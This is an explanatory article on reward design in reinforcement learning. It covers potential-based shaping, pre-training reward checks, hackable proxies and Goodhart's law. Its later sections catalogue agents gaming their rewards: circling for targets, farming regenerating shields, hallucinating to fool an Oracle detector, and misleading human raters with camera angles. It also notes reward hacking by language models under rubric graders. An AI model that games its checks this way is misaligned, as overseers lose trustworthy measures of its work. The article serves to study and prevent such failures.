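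Any potential is safe in this sense, but some help much more than others. Ng and colleagues suggested aiming for a potential equal to the highest return the agent can still achieve from each state. In the four-square corridor without discounting, these returns are 97, 98, 99 and 100. Each step towards the goal then earns 0 and each step back earns −2, so an agent could choose correctly by looking one move ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the game, so in practice designers have to estimate them.

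Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made such estimates. In a grid game where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes as intended with probability 0.8, they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative, so a square ten steps away had a potential of −12.5. In another version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order on the way to the goal. A simple potential for this version was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed. With t = 40, picking up the third flag raises the potential from −20 to −12. Designers can use the same idea to reward intermediate goals in other games.

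### Final states and time limits

The proof requires a potential of zero in every final state, which programmers can easily overlook when a game stops because time has run out. Suppose the four squares have potentials of 0, 100, 200 and 300, there is no discounting, and the game stops after nine moves. Going straight to the goal gives a return of 97. An agent that walks to square 4 and then steps back and forth until the ninth move, ending on square 4, loses 9 in step penalties. Its return is −9 if the program sets the final potential to zero, but 291 if the program leaves it at 300, which is more than the return for reaching the goal.

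*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this problem and the zero-potential remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017. It also points out that, with this remedy, in a game that gives a reward only at the goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, however close the agent came. Potential-based shaping then changes the timing of rewards within an episode but adds no lasting credit for a near miss. The paper's own method deliberately leaves nonzero potentials in final states and so gives up the standard guarantee.

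Even adding the same constant to every reward can change the best strategy if the agent's choices affect how long the game lasts. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that such a constant corresponds to a potential that is equal in every state, including the final ones, where it should be zero. In the original corridor, adding 2 to every reward changes the reward for each step from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.999, the return is then 1,000 for shuttling and about 105 for going to the goal.

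### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus must have the potential form to be safe in every possible game. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular game. For example, the 3 points for stepping right did no damage in the corridor at γ = 0.99.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, construct a small game to show how a bonus can change the best strategy. The agent can go from A directly to C, where the game ends, or take a detour through B. Suppose the designer's bonus is 3 per move and there is no discounting. The detour then collects 6 in bonuses and the direct route collects 3. Lu and colleagues set the original reward to half the difference, 1.5, for the direct route and to 0 for the detour. The direct route is therefore the better choice under the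 original rewards. Adding the bonus makes the detour better, with a total of 6 against 4.5.

The same construction works for any bonus whose total differs between the two routes. A potential-based bonus adds the same total on both, because when the final potential is zero, the total depends only on where the agent starts.

Knowing something about the game, such as which moves are impossible, doesn't always let a designer use more kinds of bonus. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential form remains the only safe one even for a much smaller set of games than Ng and colleagues had considered. Other researchers have found other changes to the reward that are safe under narrower conditions. Many rewards used in practice have no such guarantee, including those of OpenAI Five, which Berner and colleagues modelled only loosely on potentials.

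### Games with several players

In self-play, the best strategy depends on what the opponent does, so the theorem has to be restated in terms of *Nash equilibria* from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, even if each player has a different potential function.

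If we hold the other players' strategies fixed, shaping again subtracts the same starting potential from the return of each of the remaining player's strategies. A change of strategy that brought no benefit in the original game therefore brings none in the shaped game. But a game may have several equilibria, and this theoretical result doesn't determine which one self-play will reach, or whether it will reach any.

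### A first guess that experience corrects

Many learning algorithms estimate the return that follows each action in each state and correct this estimate, called a *Q-value*, after every move. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives potential-based rewards in addition to the original reward. The other receives only the original reward, but its Q-values in each state s start out higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that the same experiences produce the same corrections in both.

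In the corridor with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ = 0.999, suppose both learners step from square 1 to square 2. The first learner's Q-values all start at 0. It gets a reward of −1 for the step plus an extra 2.997, so its estimate was too low by 1.997. The second learner also gets −1, but it starts with a value of 3 for square 2, which is 2.997 after discounting, so its estimate was too low by the same amount. The two learners will also choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as they do under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions.

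Potential-based shaping therefore acts like a first guess about how good each state is, which experience later corrects. It remains useful because designers cannot easily give a neural network a chosen starting value for every state. They can also revise the potential during training, although shaping is then no longer exactly equivalent to setting starting values. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this using guidance from a model that processes both images and text. Its potentials can keep improving throughout training without changing the best strategy.

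### What the theorem leaves open

Bahrpeyma separates two questions about shaping: whether a solution to the shaped game also solves the original, and whether the shaped game is easier to solve. Potential-based shaping guarantees that a solution also solves the original game. Theory gives much less guidance on whether the shaped game is easier to solve, which determines what an agent will have learned when the training budget runs out.

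Wiewiora points out that if Q-values start too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In games without randomness, this time grows much more slowly if the values start too high. A misleading potential can therefore leave the best strategy unchanged but still prevent the agent from finding it in any practical amount of time.

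Even an ideal potential can fail if the agent's Q-values start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the highest achievable return from each square as its potential. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it improved quickly but took longer to become reliable. Starting them at 0.01 removed that delay.

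This sensitivity comes from the shaped rewards. With the ideal potential, the best moves earn 0 and all others earn less. If untried moves start with a value of 1, they look better than anything the agent has tried, so it has to test them all, possibly several times. With a starting value of −1, a mediocre move soon looks better than the alternatives and the agent keeps repeating it. Müller and Kudenko found that shifting the whole potential by a constant can compensate for poor starting values, but the shift can also make the final step look far too good or too bad.

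Discounting can also penalise an agent for making progress. If γ is 0.99 and a move raises the potential from 50 to 50.4, the extra reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. Later rewards make up for this over a whole episode, but an agent early in training that relies on immediate rewards may learn to avoid the move.

The training program must also pass on the extra rewards in full. Suppose it limits every reward to between −1 and 1, and the agent can follow a loop that raises the potential by 1 three times and then lowers it by 3. Without discounting, a lap should earn nothing. With the limit, the agent gains 3 and loses only 1, so it earns 2 per lap and can circle like the bicycle. Bahrpeyma lists reward rescaling among the common practices that add conditions to the guarantee.

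### When the original reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves whichever strategy is best under the original reward, even if it is one the designer doesn't want. In the key-and-door corridor, suppose the 0.3 for each key is part of the game's own score and the designer uses that score as the original reward. Collecting keys then gives a return of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for opening the door. Any potential-based reward lowers both returns by the same amount, so the agent still does best by ignoring the door.

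Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that a potential cannot make reaching the goal better than ending the game elsewhere if the original reward doesn't already do so. For the StarCraft II agents that flew their buildings out of reach, for instance, a potential based on army strength might have made it easier to discover how to win, but a tie would still have been just as preferable to a loss.

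### Evidence from Generals.io

Two studies of Generals.io measured how much potential-based shaping helps in a full game. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate the moves in 16,320 human games and then improved it through self-play. Leading the opponent in land, army size or castles, which are sites that produce extra troops, raised the agent's potential, and trailing lowered it. Land and army size each had a weight of 0.3, and castles had a weight of 0.4.

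Without shaping, the agent quickly settled into an aggressive style. It spent most of its time gathering troops and attacking, and experienced human players could fend it off. With shaping, it built up an advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

In theory, the two rewards have the same equilibria, yet the trained agents played in visibly different ways. The guarantee applies to where training could end up, not to what the agents had learned by the time they were compared. The comparison used only one agent of each kind, so the margin of error of 2.1 percentage points accounts for chance in the games but not in training.

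The 2026 comparison by Straka and colleagues was better controlled. They trained eight agents from random starting weights, four with shaping and four without, using the same four seeds for both groups. The average lead from shaping shrank from 150 Elo points after 24 hours to 90 after 48. This time the potential used only army and land. An agent with 20% more troops and 10% more land than its opponent had a potential of about 0.23, compared with a reward of 1 for winning. They used no discounting and set the final potential to zero. Because the players start level, the extra rewards in each complete game added up to zero.

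On average, the shaped agents were slightly behind the unshaped ones for the first 1,500 rounds of training. From round 2,500 to round 6,000, each shaped agent was ahead of the unshaped agent with the same seed. After 24 hours, at about round 5,000, the shaped agents won 75% of their games against the unshaped ones. This is similar to the 71.9% win rate in the earlier study, which corresponds to about 160 Elo points.

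After 48 hours, the shaped agents' lead depended heavily on the seed. Two shaped agents led their unshaped counterparts by 152 and 219 points. Of the other two, one led by 2 points and the other trailed by 1. The best unshaped agent was rated above two of the four shaped ones. A team that had trained only one agent with each reward could have concluded either that shaping helped a lot or that it made no difference.

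The superhuman agent from the same project learned from wins and losses alone. It trained for seven days on four processors and saw roughly ten times as many game positions as the agents in the shaping test. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the Generals.io community considers the best of all time. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 project's best agent, which had trained with shaping. A connection failure caused the one loss.

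That result doesn't isolate the effect of shaping, because the newer agent also had a different network, far more training and a curriculum that began with the two bases close together. Straka and colleagues suspect that the benefit of shaping would keep shrinking with more training, but they did not test this by training a shaped agent at the larger scale.

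## What can be checked before training

The return of a game is a sum of rewards, so a designer can calculate it for any game they can describe, including games that no agent has played. Comparing a few of these sums on paper exposes many faults in a reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues organised this work into eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The checks were written for self-driving cars, but they also suit games.

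### Eight checks

Four of the checks find definite faults in the reward: it includes guidance that could change the best policy, ranks two games in the opposite order from people, makes too much risk worthwhile, or contains a loophole. The other four find warning signs: the reward leaves out an outcome, it counts an outcome twice, the designer tuned it by trial and error, or the description of the task is incomplete.

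Knox and colleagues applied the checks to rewards from 19 published papers. For nine of these rewards, they could compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The car that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine. The other two still penalised crashes far too lightly. Even under the strictest reward, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American teenagers would earn more reward by driving than by staying parked.

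### Three checks on a racing game

Consider an invented racing game. A lap passes ten gates and takes a good driver 60 seconds. The game ends when the car finishes, when it crashes, or after 120 seconds. The designer gives 1 for each gate, 10 for finishing, −5 for a crash and −0.1 for every second. Without discounting, some possible games earn the following:

| Game | Gates, finish, crash and time | Return |
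|---|---|---|
| Fast lap in 60 seconds | 10 + 10 − 6 | 14 |
| Careful lap in 80 seconds | 10 + 10 − 8 | 12 |
| Crash halfway, after 30 seconds | 5 − 5 − 3 | −3 |
| Crash after 2 seconds | −5 − 0.2 | −5.2 |
| Slow beginner who passes six gates before time runs out | 6 − 12 | −6 |
| Car parked for 120 seconds | −12 | −12 |

The order of the returns should match the designer's preferences, but here the slow beginner earns less than a driver who hits a wall after two seconds. The early crash adds a penalty of 5 but avoids 11.8 in time penalties, so an agent that can't yet finish a lap may learn to crash at once. Raising the crash penalty to 12 removes this incentive, because the time penalty for a whole game never exceeds 12.

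The designer can then work out how much risk the rewards make worthwhile. A careful lap earns a certain 12. A fast lap earns 14 if it succeeds and, with the new penalty, −10 if the car crashes halfway. If it succeeds with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

14p − 10(1 − p) = 12

This gives a p of about 0.92, so even an agent that crashes in almost one race in twelve gets more reward by driving fast. A designer who wants at most one crash in fifty would need a crash penalty of 88. With that penalty, however, an agent gets more reward from racing than from staying parked only if it finishes at least 74% of its races, so an agent early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection and suggest, among other options, starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

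The third check is for loopholes. Suppose a gate gives a reward every time the car passes it, and a tight circle through one gate takes 4 seconds. Each circle earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The agent can circle for the first minute and drive the lap in the second minute, for a return of 15 + 10 + 10 − 12 = 23. It would still finish every race, so a designer who tracked only the finishing rate would see nothing wrong. Without the time limit, one more circle would always increase the return, and the agent would never finish, like the agent that kept collecting keys in the corridor. Rewarding each gate only once per race closes the loophole.

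These results depend on the game as well as the reward. If a circle took more than 10 seconds, circling would lose points and the original rule for gates would do no harm. The results also depend on the discount factor γ, as in the four-square corridor. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations, but a designer should repeat the calculations with the γ used in training.

### Letting scripts play the bad games

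*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of rewards for self-driving cars, argues that nobody can do such checks by hand in a complex domain and therefore calls for automatic ones. A designer can partly automate them by scripting a bad player and a good one and running both before training.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, scored scripted strategies before training an agent on a small cleaning game with four patches of dirt and a bin. The reward counted the squares that looked clean to a sensor, and a player could either carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. Over 20 random layouts, a script that hid dirt scored 24.0 on average and delivered no patches to the bin, while a script that always used the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6. The agent that Osei then trained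 on this reward hid two patches and delivered none.

Running the scripts showed that the reward was nearly the same for cleaning dirt and hiding it, but not which of the two an agent would learn. Osei points out that hiding dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long chain of correct actions, so random exploration finds hiding much sooner.

A designer can also test the code that calculates the reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing programs that grade language models' answers by running them on large numbers of generated inputs before training and looking for wrong answers that pass.

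### Hackable rewards

All these checks cover only the games that someone thought to describe or script. Skalse and colleagues asked when a reward is safe under every possible comparison. They call the designer's reward the *proxy* and the reward that measures the intended goal the *true reward*. If J(π) is the average return of a policy π, the two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies when the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

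J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The proxy reward and the true reward are *unhackable* on a set of policies if the set contains no pair, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Such pairs of true and proxy rewards arise easily. In an invented example, a racing track forks into a swamp, a road and a bridge. The true reward is championship points, and the proxy is the number of coins along the way.

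| Policy | Coins (proxy) | Points (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the swamp | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the road | 1 | 2 |
| Always take the bridge | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin between swamp and bridge | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both rewards rank the swamp, road and bridge policies in the same order. But a policy that chooses between the swamp and the bridge at random, with equal probability, collects more coins on average than the road policy and earns fewer points, so the rewards are hackable once the set includes that policy. To avoid this, the road's average reward would have to be the same fraction of the way from the swamp's to the bridge's in both coins and points. Here it is one third of the way in coins and two thirds of the way in points.

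Skalse and colleagues' main theorem extends this to longer games. It assumes that the game has finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an *open set*, meaning a policy and all the policies that differ from it by small enough changes in action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies in the set identically.

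The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of near-optimal policies, so the theorem still applies when a designer considers only well-trained agents. Potential-based shaping meets the theorem's strict requirement because it lowers every policy's average return by the same amount, but a reward that leaves out something important usually doesn't meet it.

More unhackable proxy rewards are possible when the set of policies is finite. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues also stated that every finite set with at least two policies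 that behave differently has some useful proxy that is unhackable without ranking all the policies identically.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that last statement and derives the main theorem again from a more general theory. A policy's *visit counts* record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The statement fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, as they do for the swamp, the bridge and any mixture of the two. A reward's average return either rises, falls or stays level along the whole line, so two rewards that both vary must rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders. The general theory also covers imperfect simulators. An agent that trains in a simplified copy of a game can prefer the worse of two policies even if its reward is correct.

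### What the theorem does not show

The theorem proves that a harmful switch between policies exists, but that switch may never happen in training. An agent that learns to collect as many coins as possible will always take the bridge, which also earns the most points. Its results could still fall during training if it first learned to take the road and then began to alternate between the swamp and the bridge.

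Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disaster. It also counts excellent policies that an agent is unlikely to discover while maximising the proxy, because their proxy return is low. They suggest that later work should consider how likely training is to encounter each policy.

*Correlated Proxies* starts from the behaviour designers have in mind when they write a reward. It requires the proxy reward to correlate with the true reward in games played by a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A designer who can measure the true reward can check this correlation before training, but it may disappear once an agent begins to play differently from the reference policy.

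### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, as an agent improves on a proxy reward, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically, and a simplified racing example illustrates the idea.

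Suppose a driver has 100 seconds to divide between racing, which is the true goal, and collecting coins. An untrained driver wastes almost all of it. The proxy reward gives 1 point per second of racing and 2 per second of collecting coins, so the fastest way to raise it is to add two seconds of coin collecting for every second of racing. The true and proxy rewards both rise until the driver is wasting no time, at about 33 seconds of racing and 67 of coin collecting. After that, the proxy can rise only if coin collecting replaces racing, so the time spent racing falls back to zero.

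If the proxy gives 2 points for racing and 1 for coins, the first phase ends with about 67 seconds of racing and the second phase raises this to 100. This proxy is also imperfect, but maximising it does no harm. Early results look encouraging with both proxies, and the difference appears only when the agent reaches a limit of the game and has to give up some of one activity to do more of another.

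Karwowski and colleagues tested the effect in many small artificial environments with randomly chosen rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure is weak evidence of how often the fall happens with rewards that people design, but it shows that a mismatch between proxy and true reward often causes no fall. They also derived a rule for stopping training early that requires an upper limit on how much the two rewards differ. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

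### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the effects of flawed rewards change as agents become more capable. They used a traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic in which the agent sets restrictions, a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, of three kinds. A *misweighting* proxy measures the right outcomes but gives them the wrong weights. An *ontological* proxy replaces an outcome with a different quantity, and a *scope* proxy measures an outcome over too small an area or time. They then trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

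| Environment | Proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
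| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest example comes from the traffic simulator, where the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road. The motorway traffic moved faster, but the stopped cars stayed there, and average commuting time rose sharply. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a *phase transition*.

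The designer could have found the fault with a calculation on paper. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one more wants to join. If it merges and all 21 slow to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stays stopped on the slip road, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Blocking the merge therefore earns more reward, but this calculation can't be used to predict what size of network would discover that.

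Longer training and finer control of actions also caused problems, as larger networks had. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control of acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy return stayed roughly unchanged.

These failures occurred even though, in most cases, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated in the trained agent's own games. *Correlated Proxies* later retested three of these environments. In the traffic environment, agents trained on the proxy had a median true reward of −57,380, compared with −2,280 for a policy that imitated human drivers and −930 for agents trained on the true reward. This confirms that training on the proxy can greatly reduce the true reward, but it doesn't test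 the effect of network size.

### What depends on the learner

Krakovna and colleagues warned that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. In the more recent *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward hacking became less common as language models grew, but the largest model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% even with an improved reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models did better according to a strict panel of graders, but the share of newly gained credit that the panel rejected grew at about the same rate as in smaller models. A more capable learner may be better at both the intended task and the exploit, so designers can't tell from its size alone which one it will pursue.

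The difficulty of the intended task also matters. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and models returned to hacking sooner. Some loopholes go unused. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two settings in which models never learned to exploit the grader's bias. The researchers suspect the behaviour the bias rewarded was too rare for the models to find in the time available.

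Trial runs can help predict behaviour that is hard to predict from the reward alone. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. Models that hacked more often before training did not always become dominated by hacking sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings differed. They then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when at least half of a larger model's attempts would be hacks. Across eight new training set-ups, the simulator's error for the median run was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

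A designer can work out from the reward and the rules whether a particular bad way of playing earns more reward than a good one, and can fix the reward if it does. Whether an agent will find that way of playing depends on the network, the algorithm, the discount factor, the training time and chance. In Booth and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm and the discount factor strongly affected how well the same reward worked. Small trial runs help, but they can miss a loophole that only a larger network finds, as they would have in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator.

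## Behaviour that earns reward without playing as intended

Designers discover some loopholes only by watching a trained agent, because checks on paper and small trial runs miss them. In most of the documented cases from games, the agent collected one reward repeatedly, sought novelty that brought no progress, or triggered a reward for something that had not happened. Dharna and colleagues describe many of these cases, often in the words of the researchers involved. The original papers add figures and differ on a few details.

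### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish first, but the game gives points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along the course. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI used this score as the reward. It assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so it included the game in an internal set of racing tests.

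The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared a while after being hit. It circled the lagoon, timing each lap to hit all three as they came back. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally. The score alone would have suggested superhuman play. OpenAI suggested remedies but did not report a fix. One suggestion was to train agents to imitate people, since nearly all people would try to finish the race.

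Krakovna and colleagues cite the boat as an example of badly designed reward shaping, but according to OpenAI, the points came from the game's score. Adding a potential-based reward would not have solved the problem, because circling was already the best strategy under that score.

StarCraft II agents similarly earned repeated reward from their enemies' shields. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. By default, the team earns reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning. Some enemies belong to the Protoss, a faction whose units have shields that absorb damage before their health falls and recover if nobody hits them for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss enemies, let their shields recover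 and then damage them again.

A rough calculation shows why letting enemy shields recover was worthwhile. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of these battles, explains that the original program divides the rewards by the enemies' total health and shields plus all possible bonuses, then multiplies by 20, so the return should lie between 0 and 20. Suppose there are five enemies, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and that a kill is worth 10 and a win 200. The total is 750 + 50 + 200 = 1,000, so each point of damage earns 0.02, and removing a full shield earns 1 each time it recovers. Five recoveries earn as much as all the kills and the win together, and the team can still collect those bonuses afterwards if it finishes the battle in time. *SMAClite* notes that recovery can push the actual return above 20.

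*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the behaviour developing during training. It tests the MA-Trace algorithm on 14 of these battles. In one, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fight five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The Stalkers can win by shooting, retreating when the Zealots get close, and shooting again. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every time. Later their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, so a graph of the return alone would have shown only improvement. The time limit probably explains some of the defeats, because a battle that reaches it counts as a loss, and a team that prolongs the fight to do more damage may run out of time.

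Dharna and colleagues say that the exploit was later patched, but the MA-Trace agents were still using it two years after the benchmark's release. The fix may not have reached the version that other researchers used. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which agents cannot collect repeatedly in one battle, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from it prohibitively hard in most of the battles. Another option would be to subtract reward whenever an enemy's shield recovers, so that stripping the same shield twice earns no more than stripping it once.

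The purpose of NetHack is to fetch an amulet, but the score rises whenever the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition "camped" on the early levels, where they collected reward by killing one weak monster after another and made no progress towards the amulet.

Another agent trained on NetHack's score did almost the opposite. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports that it rushed downwards to earn points for reaching new levels and collecting gold, although it was too inexperienced for the monsters it met there. It also killed its pet in 99.4% of games. The pet helps the player, but killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points. It would be hard to predict from the scoring rules alone which of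 these habits a particular agent would learn.

Klissarov and colleagues asked a language model, Llama 2, to compare pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens." They then trained a second network to turn these preferences into a reward for each message. To stop an agent from earning the same reward endlessly, they divided each message's reward by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. The second appearance earns 1/8 of the full reward and the third earns 1/27, so even endless repetition would earn a total of only about 1.2 times the reward for the first appearance.

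When the researchers removed this division, the agent got stuck in loops. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful in ordinary play. But the version of NetHack tested had no action for using these items, so the agent kept pursuing objects that could not help it.

### Rewards for novelty

Some designers reward an agent for reaching situations it has not seen before, because exploring may lead it to rewards it would otherwise miss. Peter Whidden tried this with the role-playing game Pokémon Red, in which a player may wander for hours before achieving anything the game records.

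At every step, Whidden's program compared the current screen with a collection of shrunken images of the screen. If no stored image was similar enough, the program gave the agent a reward and added the new image. The agent quickly learned to leave the starting room and go outdoors, but then it stayed in one part of the first town.

Whidden found that the area had animated water, animated flowers and characters walking about, which together produced a steady supply of new images. Suppose the water has 8 animation frames, the flowers have 4, and three characters can each stand on any of 10 squares. If all of these vary independently, the screen can show 8 × 4 × 10³ = 32,000 different images while the agent stands still. The agent could earn reward much more easily by watching the scenery than by walking to the next town.

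Whidden fixed the problem with the water by raising the threshold for novelty, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. If the threshold is too high, however, a new room that looks much like an old one earns nothing. The novelty reward was still useful overall. It helped the agent travel from the first town through the forest beyond it, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*.

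Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, because a television showing random static would hold such an agent's attention too. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap depended on the agent observing individual pixels. If it had received a list of the objects on the screen, the movement of the flowers would not have counted as new. However, the agent might then have found another way to produce novelty, such as creating unusual combinations of objects.

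Later Pokémon agents also exploited particular rewards. *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, reports this behaviour in ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system.

### Detectors that can be fooled

Rewarding an achievement requires a program that detects it. Even if the designer chose the right achievement, an agent can earn the reward without the achievement when the detector makes mistakes.

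OpenAI researchers ran into this problem in Minecraft, where players gather materials to make tools that let them gather better materials. They first trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, a method called Video Pre-Training. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for obtaining items on the way to harder goals. According to Dharna and colleagues, the program that gave these rewards also counted items that appeared because of a glitch in the inventory screen. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item can appear there even though the player never made it and cannot use it.

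The agent learned to collect rewards for these phantom items. A phantom crafting table cannot be used to make a wooden pickaxe, so the agent could not reach the later stages of the game. The researchers believe this is the main reason it failed to learn even the steps that come before making a pickaxe. They avoided the problem by starting from a different network, which had extra training on the first few minutes of human games. People nearly always craft basic items properly in those minutes, and the researchers think imitating them made this network more likely to do the same.

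The detector in the most elaborate case checked whether a NetHack agent had found the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. The task gave a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing for getting closer. Klissarov and colleagues added the reward they had built from Llama 2's preferences and trained an agent on both. It completed the task in about 30% of games, whereas no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%, possibly from a later version of the paper.)

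The researchers examined the agent's play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. In NetHack, eating a yellow mold can make the player hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. The agent then looked for another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and the monster came to look like the Oracle before the hallucination wore off, the detector marked the task as complete, because it checked what the nearby character looked like but not whether the player was hallucinating.

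Nobody had asked Llama 2 to reward hallucination, but its preferences favoured killing monsters and gave a high rating to messages such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" These preferences may have helped the agent learn the first steps of the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues call the general problem *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unwanted behaviour when a designer adds them together.

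The researchers then changed the task so that finding the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. A newly trained agent still reached the Oracle in some games, though less often than before. The combined reward could therefore produce the intended behaviour once the shortcut was removed.

The agent's behaviour also changed when the researchers reworded the language model's instructions for giving preferences, while keeping their meaning almost the same. With the original detector still in place, an agent trained on the resulting reward went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The same rewording had no significant effect on the separate task of maximising the game's score. It would have been very hard to predict from the two sets of instructions that only one would lead to hallucination.

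People can mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour, much as a program can. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

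### The same reward in different situations

Dharna and colleagues conclude from the CoastRunners case that designers must examine a reward together with the whole game. They think the boat would probably not have circled with a different arrangement of targets or on a course without a lagoon. OpenAI did not test this, but other cases allow a more direct comparison.

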